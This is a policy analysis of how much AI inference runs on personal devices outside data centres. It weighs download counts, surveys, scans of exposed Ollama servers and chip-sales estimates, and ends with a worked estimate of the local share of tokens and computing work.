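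Cybersecurity specialists cite the Clipper chip, a US government design of the 1990s that encrypted communications but gave officials a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* reports that a researcher at AT&T exposed a major flaw in the chip in 1994, and that only one commercial phone ever included it. Supporters of location checks reply that iPhones can already report where they are, and that their owners can disable them remotely after a theft, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports. The iPhone comparison works better for checking location than for measuring inference. In one location-check design, trusted servers estimate a chip's distance from how long it takes to answer a signal, so they learn nothing about its work. An inference meter would have to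 distinguish running a model from playing a game, which requires closer inspection of the chip's activity.

Some researchers who want more oversight also worry about privacy. Ansari writes that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) explains that governments could oversee AI without looking at individuals when only a few large companies had enough computing power to matter, and that small models on scattered machines remove this advantage. The paper asks how much privacy each kind of user should have. It suggests, among other things, setting thresholds for what unregistered, anonymous users may do, which would leave most people alone. This partly answers the privacy objection, but somebody would still have to find out who had crossed the threshold.

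Ball also expects monitored chips to encourage an underground market, since people can already run sophisticated models on ordinary hardware. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* makes a similar point about banning models. Anyone, including government evaluators, can test a model whose weights are public. It argues that restrictions would hide the models from American researchers while leaving them available to everyone else. This is very close to Ansari's argument about displacement, since both camps expect controls in one place to push use to another. They disagree about whether to extend the controls or drop them.

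Critics of compute metrics argue that compute is a poor guide to harm. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from Cohere, a company that develops language models, argues that training compute doesn't reliably indicate what a model can do, because data quality and design also matter. It cites Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed the older, 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Cohere adds that risk also depends on other factors, such as how people use the model. If training compute is a poor guide to a model's risks, the total amount of computation done on laptops is probably a worse one. Even Aarne and Petrie accept part of this argument. A model that searches software for flaws does the same computation for a defender as for an attacker, so a chip cannot detect malicious use.

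Cohere's evidence also supports the displacement camp. If an 8-billion-parameter model can beat one more than twenty times its size, rules that cover only the largest training runs will miss some capable models that fit on a laptop.

Opponents of metering must also explain what governments should do instead. The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, argues that a right to compute "keeps the focus on bad conduct, not tools", since state laws already prohibit almost all harmful uses of AI. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that opponents of blanket bans on open-weight models similarly want regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse. In July 2026, companies signed a joint letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compares open models with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. According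 to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, the 25 signatories included Nvidia, which sells chips, and Hugging Face, which distributes models.

Ball opposes chip monitoring but offers one of the best objections to relying on laws against misuse. If an AI system committed 10,000 successful frauds in a day, police would have to pursue each case separately, while the developer might have had little duty to prevent any of them. Ball wants most policing to happen after the fact, but would also regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, which are few and easy to find. Such rules could cover how a company tests a model before publishing it, but not much of what happens afterwards, because, as Ball acknowledges, people with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power.

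### The questions that divide them

All three camps expect some people to keep running models on hardware that nobody supervises. They disagree about the count on five questions, and the answer to one can mislead without the others. If local use is large but local models are weak, the missing figure matters for forecasting electricity demand and estimating how much people rely on AI, but much less for preventing catastrophes. If local use is small but includes very capable models, the total could look reassuring even though a few users posed a serious risk. Whether people have a right to own and use computers (premise 10) is a judgement about what governments may do, which no measurement can settle.

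| Question | Premises it tests | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How large is local use? | 8 | If it is small, data-centre counts come close to the total. If it is large or growing, they understate AI use and may miss customers who have moved. |
| What can local models do? | 1, 3, 5, 6 | If only the largest systems pose serious risks, exempting consumer devices costs little. If local models are close behind, rules on data centres leave much of the risk in place. |
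| Can people pool scattered devices? | 2 | If pooling works well, many owners could together supply what a data centre does, and nobody would have to stockpile chips. |
| Can anyone count local use in a way that owners accept? | 11, 12 | If surveys or anonymous totals are accurate enough, governments can measure use without inspecting it. Otherwise they must give up either the count or some privacy. |
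| Which policies need the count? | 4, 7, 9, 13, 14 | A rule that developers must test models before release needs no usage figure. A claim that restricting cloud access reduced AI use does need one. |

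## What downloads, surveys, company disclosures and network scans show about local use

To test whether many small deployments add up to a significant amount of AI use (premise 8), governments need evidence of what people run on their own machines. Download counts show that people get models for desktop use on a large scale, and network scans find thousands of machines ready to run them, but neither measures how many answers the models produce. Surveys and company figures could supply part of that information, though they have errors of their own.

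### Model downloads

Hugging Face is the largest public host of open-weight models. In 2025 it grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models, according to Hugging Face (2026). It publishes a download count for each model, which many people treat as a measure of popularity.

Hugging Face's download counts include more than downloads. A model often consists of several files, so Hugging Face usually picks one small settings file and counts the requests for it. These include HEAD requests, which ask for details about a file without fetching it, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. A program that checks whether its copy is up to date can therefore add to the count without downloading anything. For GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, Hugging Face counts every file, so someone who copies a folder holding the same model at three levels of quantisation adds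 three downloads. The all-time totals can also fall. In a forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, one person replying advises treating such drops as revisions to the counter.

Estimates of local use depend heavily on the counting method. Friedman (2026), in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top model had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample's total, which implies about 2.8 billion downloads across the sample. Hugging Face's public counters normally cover the previous 30 days, so this would be more than 200 downloads in a month for each of the site's 13 million users. People can download most models without an account, but automated software must still have made a large share of the requests.

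*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses cleaned data from Hugging Face's internal logs. It counts at most one download per user per day and leaves out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. On this basis, 851,000 models were downloaded 2.2 billion times between June 2020 and August 2025. Friedman's 3,000 models thus appear to have gained more raw downloads in a month than Longpre and colleagues counted in five years. Real growth explains some of the difference, but the monthly rate would have had to rise about eightyfold to explain all of it.

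Cleaning does not remove all the downloads made by automated tests. vLLM's developers, for example, test their software by loading OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone uses. To reduce this effect, Longpre and colleagues also produced figures that count only downloads in the first year after a model's creation. This excludes much of the automated traffic, but also downloads by real users of older models.

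Chatbots account for a minority of downloads. The most-downloaded model in Friedman's sample, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has only about 23 million parameters and turns text into a list of numbers so that a search program can find similar passages. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's mid-year report, puts its downloads at 1.55 billion in seven months. If each downloaded copy had processed one 200-token passage, the total computation would have equalled roughly 140,000 chatbot responses at 10¹⁴ FLOP each. The same analysis attributes 83% of all-time downloads to models with fewer than 1 billion parameters and 1% to models with more than 100 billion. Among the heavily downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues studied in detail, those that generate text received 22% of downloads.

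Some downloads go to company servers rather than personal devices, since both fetch models from Hugging Face in the same way. Among models less than a year old, DeepSeek-R1 was the most downloaded in the year to August 2025. It has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so much of the demand for it probably came from organisations with large servers.

The account that published a file is a better clue to where people run it. Volunteers and companies convert popular models into formats for particular programs. The account lmstudio-community does this for the LM Studio desktop program, and in the same year it received 16.4% of the downloads of recent models. Another 2.6% went to mlx-community, which converts models for Apple's chips. Together, the two accounts received nearly a fifth of the downloads, which is good evidence that many people download models to run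 on their own computers. These shares leave out people who get their files from other accounts, and they give extra weight to enthusiasts who try every new release. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

The supply of files for local use is growing quickly. According to The AI Wire, the number of Hugging Face repositories, or model pages, that declare the GGUF format grew by 464% in seven months of 2026. Repositories for Transformers, a library that developers commonly use on servers, grew by 16%. But one person with a script can convert hundreds of models, whether or not anyone wants them. Of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models, Qwen's developers published only 54. The growth therefore shows that local users have more choice, but it is much weaker evidence of how many local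 users there are.

Comparing downloads between models can also mislead, because one copy on a server may serve thousands of people while a copy on a laptop usually serves one. theCUBE Research, an industry analyst firm, reports that Qwen models had about two billion downloads over the period the mid-year report covers, about 55 times as many as models from Moonshot, another Chinese developer. Moonshot publishes almost no models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, so most people who use its models probably reach them through a server someone else runs. Personal computers therefore probably account for a smaller share of use than of downloads.

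Download counts for the programs that run models have similar weaknesses. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from a data security company, puts downloads of Ollama from Docker Hub at 100 million. Docker Hub distributes software in ready-made packages, mainly to developers and server operators. Repeated automated downloads make this figure much too high as a count of users. It also omits everyone who installed Ollama's ordinary desktop version and does not show which models people ran. A count of downloads from Ollama's own library would at least show which models people downloaded.

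### Surveys, company figures and app statistics

Surveys can cover people whose computers send no usage data. Researchers can ask a random sample of the public whether they ran a model on their own machine in the past week, which program they used and how often. The main weakness of surveys is that many people don't know where their AI runs. An iPhone owner whose phone ranks notifications with a local model may never think of this as using AI, so a survey will miss most of the inference that happens in the background. Surveys can also overcount local use, since someone who uses one of Ollama's cloud models may report it as local.

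Survey results for developers can't be applied to the general public, because developers are much more likely than other people to own a powerful computer and to know how to install a model on it. A question about whether someone has "used" a local model also counts a person who tried one last year the same as a person who sends it 500 requests a day. A good survey could estimate the number of local users and roughly how often they use a model, but few people could say how many tokens it generated for them.

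Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung all build AI features into devices, and each could disclose several numbers about them. The easiest to publish is how many devices can run a feature. This is the maximum number of users, and the actual number may be far lower because some owners never turn the feature on or open it. A count of monthly users would be closer to local use, but unless the company separated them, it would combine people whose requests stayed on the device with people whose requests went to a server. The most useful number would be how many times the local model ran.

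The private reports that Google and Microsoft receive through ML Kit and ONNX Runtime come close to that. If the companies published totals, they would still miss apps built with other tools. Microsoft's total could also overstate language model use, because a photo app that sorts 10,000 pictures may add as many runs as a chatbot that writes 10,000 tokens. Apple would have to estimate its total from users who opt in to sharing trends.

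App stores and market research companies estimate how many people install or open an app. These estimates tend to overstate local inference because an open app may be idle or using a cloud model. They also miss the models built into phones and operating systems, which need no separate app.

Download counts are also hard to interpret because a website can run a model in a visitor's browser, using the visitor's own computer. Two of the ten most-downloaded recent models in the data that Longpre and colleagues collected were small versions of Llama and Qwen, packaged for software that runs models in browsers and on phones as well as on PCs. Each received about 1% of downloads. Some of those downloads probably went to people who had opened a web page without knowing that it fetched a model. Downloads can overstate use, because a visitor may leave before the model writes anything, or understate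 it, because the browser may keep the file and use it many times without downloading it again.

### The SentinelLABS and Censys scan

Network scans can detect machines set up to run models locally. Ollama normally accepts requests on port 11434, one of the numbered channels through which programs receive internet traffic. If the owner has opened that port to the internet, anyone who connects can see that Ollama is running and which models are installed. A scanning company can try that port on every public internet address and list the machines that respond.

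In the study described earlier, SentinelLABS and Censys scanned for 293 days and recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 machines in 130 countries. About 30% of the machines were in China and just over 20% were in the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*.

Most of the hosts appeared only occasionally. About 23,000 hosts, 13% of the total, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. These hosts appeared roughly 240 times each on average, so their owners probably leave them running all the time. Another 36% of hosts appeared only once and accounted for less than 1% of observations.

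SentinelLABS says the persistent hosts generate most of the "activity", but the 76% is their share of observations, not of inference. An observation records only that a host responded to the scanner, so a server that responded 240 times may have run no inference for its owner.

The study sorted the hosts by network in two ways. Sorting by type of network put 56% on fixed-line telecoms networks, including those that serve homes. A broader grouping put 32% on telecoms and residential networks and 32% on the networks of hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS considers both results accurate and attributes the difference to the difficulty of classifying internet addresses. One method left 16% of hosts unlabelled and the other left 19%. Telecoms networks also serve offices and small businesses, so even the lower figure may overstate the share of hosts in people's homes.

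Hosts on telecoms and residential networks had more models installed than other hosts but were less likely to have one running. This is consistent with people collecting models on a personal machine and using them occasionally. Hosts at small cloud companies behaved more like permanent services.

The scan is good evidence of which models people choose when they run their own. Of the quantisations, 72% used 4 bits per weight and 19% used 16. The most common model size, found on 26% of hosts, was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which fits on many gaming cards at 4 bits. Download counts suggest much smaller models, because small search and classification models dominate them. The median model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had only 406 million parameters.

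The same 4-bit format was the most common on academic, cloud and residential networks, so the preference probably extends to many machines that scanners cannot reach. The average number of models per host rose from three in March to four between September and December. About 48% of hosts advertised the ability to call tools, meaning that the model could ask other software to act, but this does not show that anyone had connected such software.

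### Why counts of exposed servers range from 1,100 to 300,000

Other researchers have published very different totals. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a count for a single day. Several others used search engines that store the results of internet scans. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used FOFA, while *Vulnerable Ollama instances* (Acherir and Frederic, 2025), *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) and Cisco's count used Shodan. The highest figure, about 300,000, comes from Cyera's advisory of May 2026.

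| Date | Who counted | Method | Ollama servers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Hou and colleagues | FOFA search | 155,423 |
| July 2025 | Acherir and Frederic | Shodan search | 270,988 |
| September 2025 | Cisco | Shodan search | 1,139 |
| September 2025 | Censys | Scan, one day | 21,100 |
| 2025, over 293 days | SentinelLABS and Censys | Repeated scans | 175,108 |
| April 2026 | insecurestack | Shodan search | Over 25,000 |
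| May 2026 | Cyera | Not stated | About 300,000 |

The one-day count and the 293-day count agree better than they seem to. The 7.23 million observations over 293 days average about 24,700 a day. If the scanner recorded each reachable host about once a day, that is also the average number of hosts per day, close to the 21,100 that Censys found in September. The larger total includes every host that appeared, even if it was online for only an hour. It may also count some machines more than once, because internet providers often change their customers' addresses and a home computer with a new address can look like a new host.

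The figures are also inflated by honeypots, fake servers that security researchers set up to attract and study attackers. More than half of the hosts in the one-day count were on a single Amazon network, and over 70% of the hosts there offered 49 or more services. At Hetzner, a German hosting company, no host offered more than 26. A real Ollama server has little reason to offer dozens of unrelated services, so Censys removed every host with more than 45. That left about 10,600, half the original number. SentinelLABS does not mention a similar filter, so its 175,108 may include many honeypots.

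The same problem may affect the FOFA figures. Hou and colleagues checked a subset of their results by hand, but Amazon hosted 88,257 of the 320,102 services they found. The total covers 15 programs, not just Ollama, and includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that may not be running an AI model.

Cyera gives no method for its figure of 300,000, so nobody can check what it includes. It resembles the Shodan total from July 2025 and may come from a similar search. Such totals are unreliable because a search engine counts the stored records that match a query, and the count depends on the wording of the query, the age of the records and how well the engine recognises the program. Acherir and Frederic noted that results on Ollama's usual port were less prone to error, and that many of their own results were on other ports.

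Taken literally, the Shodan results would mean that the number of exposed servers fell by more than 99% between July and September 2025 and then rose 22-fold by April 2026. insecurestack compared its result only with Cisco's and concluded that better indexing could not explain the whole increase. The much higher result from July 2025 makes it doubtful that these figures measure growth at all.

Censys's filtered figure of 10,600 is the best-supported count of real servers reachable at one time, because Censys explains how it counted them and what it removed. The figure is for one day in September 2025, and the number may have risen since. Cyera's figure of 300,000 should not be used as a count of machines online at once without an explanation of how Cyera reached it.

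### Why exposed servers cannot stand in for private devices

Even a perfect count of exposed servers would cover an unusual group of machines, because Ollama is closed to the internet by default. Home routers usually block incoming connections too, so the owner of a home computer may have to change the router's settings as well as Ollama's. A rented cloud server often has a public address from the start. Scans therefore overrepresent servers and underrepresent laptops, and a search for Ollama misses all phones running Apple's or Google's built-in models.

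Analysts cannot estimate total installations from the number of exposed servers, because nobody knows what share of Ollama users expose their machines. A count of 10,600 exposed servers would imply about 1 million installations if one in 100 users did so, and 106 million if one in 10,000 did. More scanning would not reveal the share, because calculating it requires counting the machines that scanners cannot reach.

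Many exposed servers also do little work. Censys sent two short questions to every model listed on the 10,600 hosts, and about 1,500 hosts answered at least one question. Some of the others may have been too slow to respond in time. insecurestack checked 254 servers in the European Union at different times of day and night and found that 8–12% had a model loaded in memory. It describes these servers as actively serving inference, but a model can stay in memory for a while after its last answer.

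No scan counted tokens, because a scanner receives replies only to its own messages and cannot observe other people's requests. A server that a student forgot about and one that summarises documents for a company every night could each respond to the scanner 250 times in a year and leave identical records. Some of the work on exposed servers may also be for strangers who found them, so a server's users may live in a different country from the server.

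Scans show that on one day in September 2025, at least 1,500 machines outside the main commercial AI services could answer a question from anyone who found them. For the displacement camp, this confirms that some capable models run where no AI company supervises them. It does not show that these models handle a significant share of AI use, or that their share is growing.

### What each source can show

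This section compares the sources on four points. Presence means that a machine has a model or a program that can run one. Activity means that somebody has used it, and volume is the number of tokens it processed. Location means the country the machine is in and whether it is a personal device or a server in a data centre.

| Source | Presence | Activity | Volume | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
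| Hugging Face downloads | Partly; some requests fetch no model | No | No | Public data give the developer's country, not the user's; the file format hints at the type of machine |
| Ollama downloads from Docker Hub | Shows the program, not the models | No | No | No |
| Surveys | Yes, if people know what they have | Yes, from memory | Rough frequency at best | Country, but people may confuse local and cloud use |
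| Company counts of AI-capable devices | Shows that a device could run a model | No | No | Type of device, and perhaps sales region |
| Usage reports held by Google and Microsoft | Yes, for apps that use their tools | Yes | Partly; Google receives input and output sizes, Microsoft the number and length of runs | Shows that the work ran on the device |
| App statistics | Shows the program | Shows that someone opened it | No | Often the country, but local and cloud use are mixed |
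| SentinelLABS and Censys scan | Yes, for exposed machines | Shows that a machine responded, and whether a model was running | No | Country and network, with gaps |
| Censys test questions | Yes, for exposed machines | Shows that a model could answer | No | Network |
| insecurestack sample | Yes, for 254 servers | Shows whether a model was in memory | No | EU country |

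## How large the uncounted share of AI computing could be

Nobody has a total for local inference, but other figures limit how large it could be. Chip sales show roughly how much capacity data centres have, memory speeds cap what a personal device can do for one user, and some cloud companies announce how many tokens they process. For language models, under middling assumptions, the local share is about 0.1% of tokens and 0.01% of computing work. The inputs are so uncertain that either figure could be wrong by a factor of 100. Counting cameras and other devices that run AI on images could make the local share much larger.

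### How Epoch AI counts data-centre chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is the most detailed public estimate of the world's AI computing capacity. It expresses capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's maximum rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

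Chip companies rarely publish sales figures for each model, so Epoch AI mostly estimates sales from revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre computing every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue among chip models, using executives' comments to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. For H100s and the similar H200s, it estimates a 2024 price of $25,000 to $32,000. At those prices, $10 billion of revenue would correspond to about 310,000 to 400,000 chips.

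Epoch AI accounts for uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with prices and revenue shares drawn at random from plausible ranges. It uses the median result as its estimate and the spread of results to calculate a 90% confidence interval. For most chips, the top of the interval is about twice the bottom.

Counting Google's chips takes an extra step because Google buys them through the chip designer Broadcom and doesn't disclose how many. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, then estimates the price of each chip from its manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

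Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allow a check on the method. He said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it is 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell.

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 across all the companies it covers. Fewer were running, because buyers need time to install chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of the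 year, which favours the higher figure. But Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, for example when it sells them to a server manufacturer, so the delay between sale and operation could be longer than the installation time.

These totals are already out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's figures imply sales of between 10 and 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as high, the total would reach roughly 45 to 53 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that in one quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of all the capacity the industry had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that growth is slowing, but the slowdown isn't statistically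 significant and could be a lull between chip generations.

### What the data-centre count leaves uncertain

Capacity figures cover chips used for every purpose, including training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading AI developers had in December 2025. The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than half the capacity then operating. OpenAI, which had the most, used about half its computing in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training. Much of the capacity outside those five developers runs other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose posts and advertisements. Outside analysts estimated in mid-2025 that these systems took about half of Meta's AI computing.

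The count can also be badly wrong for a single company. Amazon designs a chip called Trainium2, which the AI developer Anthropic uses heavily. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* described an early estimate of how many Amazon had, based on two large data centres that Amazon had built for Anthropic. These held about 1.3 million chips, which Epoch AI guessed was about half of the total, so it estimated roughly 2.5 million. In February 2026, Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million, and Epoch AI (2026) corrected its figure the following month.

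Epoch AI had a good count of the chips at the two sites, but its original estimate was 1.8 times too high because it assumed the wrong share of the total for them. An analyst who estimates all Ollama installations from the exposed ones must make the same kind of assumption with much less evidence. The mistake had little effect on the world total because the 1.1 million chips removed were equivalent to about 730,000 H100s, under 4% of the capacity sold.

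Epoch AI has erred in both directions. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of Google's capacity by 36% after experts advised that Google switches to new chips faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Published world totals have therefore changed with revisions as well as new sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put it at 17.1 million.

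### The rated capacity of consumer devices

Epoch AI's sales figures leave out gaming cards, professional graphics cards, car chips and the processors in ordinary phones and computers. Epoch AI accepts that consumer devices can run small models but thinks that together "they do not seem very significant". It notes that data-centre products have made up close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years, and that Nvidia's data-centre division accounted for about $200 billion of the $800 billion that all chip companies earned in 2025. It also says that dedicated AI chips are much better for AI computing than ordinary processors.

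Revenue is a poor guide to capacity, however, because buyers pay far more for the same amount of arithmetic in a data-centre chip than in a phone or a gaming card. Counting devices gives a very different picture. Manufacturers ship roughly 1.2 billion smartphones and 250 million PCs a year. An estimate might assume that 1 billion phones now in use can each run 35 trillion operations per second, the rating Apple gave the AI processor in its iPhone 15 Pro. It might also assume that 100 million PCs meet Microsoft's minimum of 40 trillion for its "Copilot+" label, and that people own 100 million gaming cards that average 150 trillion.

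The table converts these assumptions into H100-equivalents. Its last column shows how much of that capacity the devices could use if each wrote text for one person. The memory speeds are also assumed, round numbers.

| Device | Assumed number | Memory speed of each | Rated capacity, H100-equivalents | Usable when writing for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 1 billion | 60 GB per second | 17.7 million | 120,000 |
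| PCs | 100 million | 100 GB per second | 2.0 million | 20,000 |
| Gaming cards | 100 million | 400 GB per second | 7.6 million | 80,000 |
| Total | 1.2 billion | | 27.3 million | 220,000 |

The usable capacity of these devices, shown in the last column, is less than 1% of their rated capacity, even if every device ran a model day and night. Their rated capacity exceeds that of all the data-centre chips sold by the end of 2025, so comparing rated capacities would give the false impression that governments were missing most of the world's AI computing.

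### Why memory speed sets the limit

Like the gaming card described earlier, any chip that writes for one person spends most of its time reading weights from memory. Its maximum speed is:

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the active weights

An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight fills 4 gigabytes, and a laptop must read all of it from memory to generate each token. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes per second can therefore generate at most 25 tokens per second. Each token takes 16 billion operations, so the laptop performs at most 400 billion operations per second, which is 1% of its advertised 40 trillion.

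A smaller model does not use more of the chip. The same laptop could write about 67 tokens per second with a 3-billion-parameter model, but each token would take proportionally less arithmetic. The number of parameters cancels out:

maximum FLOP/s = 2 × memory speed ÷ bytes per weight

When each weight takes 4 bits (half a byte), every device does at most four operations per byte it reads, regardless of model size. This formula gives the last column of the table.

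Data centres avoid most of this waste by serving many people at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with about 1 trillion parameters. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, adding users raises the rack's output until about 870 people share it, when arithmetic speed becomes the limit. After adjusting its calculations to match 111 test runs on real hardware, Epoch AI estimates that a rack can generate about 400,000 tokens per second. That is more than 5,000 tokens per second for each chip, over 200 times the laptop's best speed, with a model over 100 times as large.

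The formula gives a maximum speed, and real devices are slower. In the tests Epoch AI used, data-centre chips reached only about 30% of their rated memory speed, partly because they also had to pass data to one another. A personal device doesn't have to do this, but its battery and cooling limit its speed. Long conversations also slow text generation, because the device must read the stored context as well as the model's weights.

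A device can do more arithmetic than the formula suggests in two ways. It can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, reading each weight once for many of them, so summarising a long document uses much more of the chip's capacity than writing a story. It can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI reports that the best versions triple writing speed for a fixed number of simultaneous users. Even a threefold gain would leave the laptop at a few per cent of its rated speed.

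Idle time reduces the total much further. If each device in the table generated text for an hour a day, together they would average about 9,000 H100-equivalents. At the 10% utilisation Epoch AI assumed for ChatGPT, 16 million H100-equivalents in data centres would average 1.6 million. Epoch AI is therefore probably right that consumer devices matter little for running language models, although the revenue figures are weak evidence for this.

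### How many tokens cloud companies process

The local share also depends on how much text data centres process. Few companies publish totals, and those that do count different things.

Google reports 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its platforms, or about 10¹⁴ a day. Epoch AI thinks this very likely includes both input and output. Including input makes the total much larger, because a chatbot may process a long document to produce a short answer. If Google's models process eight input tokens for every output token, they generate about 130 million output tokens per second.

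In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, was processing 6 billion tokens per minute, not counting ChatGPT. In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said its Doubao models were processing more than 50 trillion tokens per day, including use by both its own apps and its cloud customers. Both figures are about a year old, and current use is probably much higher.

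For all providers together, Epoch AI cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter from Exponential View, a technology newsletter.

| Total | Tokens per day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2026 | 10¹⁴ | All Google platforms; probably input and output |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 9 × 10¹² | The API only, without ChatGPT |
| ByteDance, December 2025 | Over 5 × 10¹³ | Doubao models in ByteDance's apps and for its customers |
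| Exponential View, 2026 | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ | All providers |

Adding up the company figures would miss most of OpenAI's traffic and all of Anthropic's and Microsoft's. It would also combine totals from different dates, which matters because token volumes in this market have been growing about tenfold a year, according to evidence Epoch AI cites.

None of the totals shows how large the models are, and Epoch AI calls the unknown average model size a major weakness in its comparison of supply and demand.

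Local and cloud token counts can be compared only if both include the same kinds of tokens. If models on laptops process eight input tokens for every output token, an analyst who counted only their output but used Google's total of input and output for the cloud would understate local use by a factor of nine.

### A worked estimate

The computing work done by language models on personal devices each day is:

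local FLOP = devices in use × tokens per device × 2 × active parameters

Suppose that 100 million devices each process 10,000 tokens a day on a model with 3 billion parameters. Suppose also that cloud services process 10¹⁴ tokens a day, about as many as Google does, on models with 100 billion active parameters. These inputs are illustrative, not measured.

| | Tokens per day | FLOP per token | FLOP per day |
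|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 10¹² | 6 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Cloud | 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Local share | About 1% | | 0.03% |

The local work is tiny compared with the capacity of data centres. About 350 H100s running at 10% of their rated speed could do it. Epoch AI removed the equivalent of roughly 2,000 times as many H100s when it corrected its count of Amazon's chips.

Local devices account for a larger share of AI's electricity use than of its FLOP, because a device that serves one person is inefficient. At its maximum speed, a laptop with the memory described above would take two and a half minutes to write 10,000 tokens with the 3-billion-parameter model. If it drew 60 watts, it would use 2.5 watt-hours. If 100 million laptops each did this once a day, their average draw would be about 10 megawatts. The 350 H100s would need about 0.6 megawatts, including servers and cooling.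 Still, Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take 30 gigawatts, and 10 megawatts is about 0.03% of that.

Tokens are a better measure of displacement than FLOP. If people moved 10¹² tokens a day from cloud models to smaller models on their laptops, the cloud would lose 1% of its work, because each of those tokens would otherwise have run on a model with 100 billion active parameters. The laptops would add only 3% as much work as the cloud lost, so a regulator who measured displacement by the computing work added on personal devices would miss nearly all of it. The move would make sense for users only if the smaller models were good enough for their tasks.

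### Which inputs matter most

Some evidence exists to replace the round numbers for cloud use, but for local use we can only set limits on the amount.

The number of devices is the hardest to estimate. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, many of whom work with models on servers, so 10 million devices running a language model each day is a reasonable low value. A high value of 1 billion would mean that nearly every recent phone with a built-in language model ran it daily.

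The low value for tokens per device is 1,000 a day, enough for two short questions with answers of a few hundred words. The high value is 30,000 a day, which is over 20,000 words, or about a quarter of a novel. Active parameters in local models range from 1 billion, which suits a phone, to 8 billion, the bottom of the most common size range on exposed Ollama servers.

The middle value for cloud tokens is Exponential View's estimate. The three company totals add up to about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, so the true figure is unlikely to be below 2 × 10¹⁴. If volumes have kept growing tenfold a year since the spring, the figure is now about 1.4 × 10¹⁵. We assume that cloud models have between 10 billion and 100 billion active parameters, the upper value being Epoch AI's assumption for GPT-4o.

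With every input at its middle value, personal devices process 0.1% of tokens and do about 0.011% of the computing work. The last column of the table shows how the share of computing work changes when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Lowest local share | Middle | Highest local share | Resulting share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices in daily use | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 0.001% to 0.11% |
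| Tokens per device per day | 1,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 0.002% to 0.07% |
| Active parameters, cloud | 100 billion | 30 billion | 10 billion | 0.003% to 0.03% |
| Active parameters, local | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion | 0.004% to 0.03% |
| Cloud tokens per day | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.004% to 0.03% |

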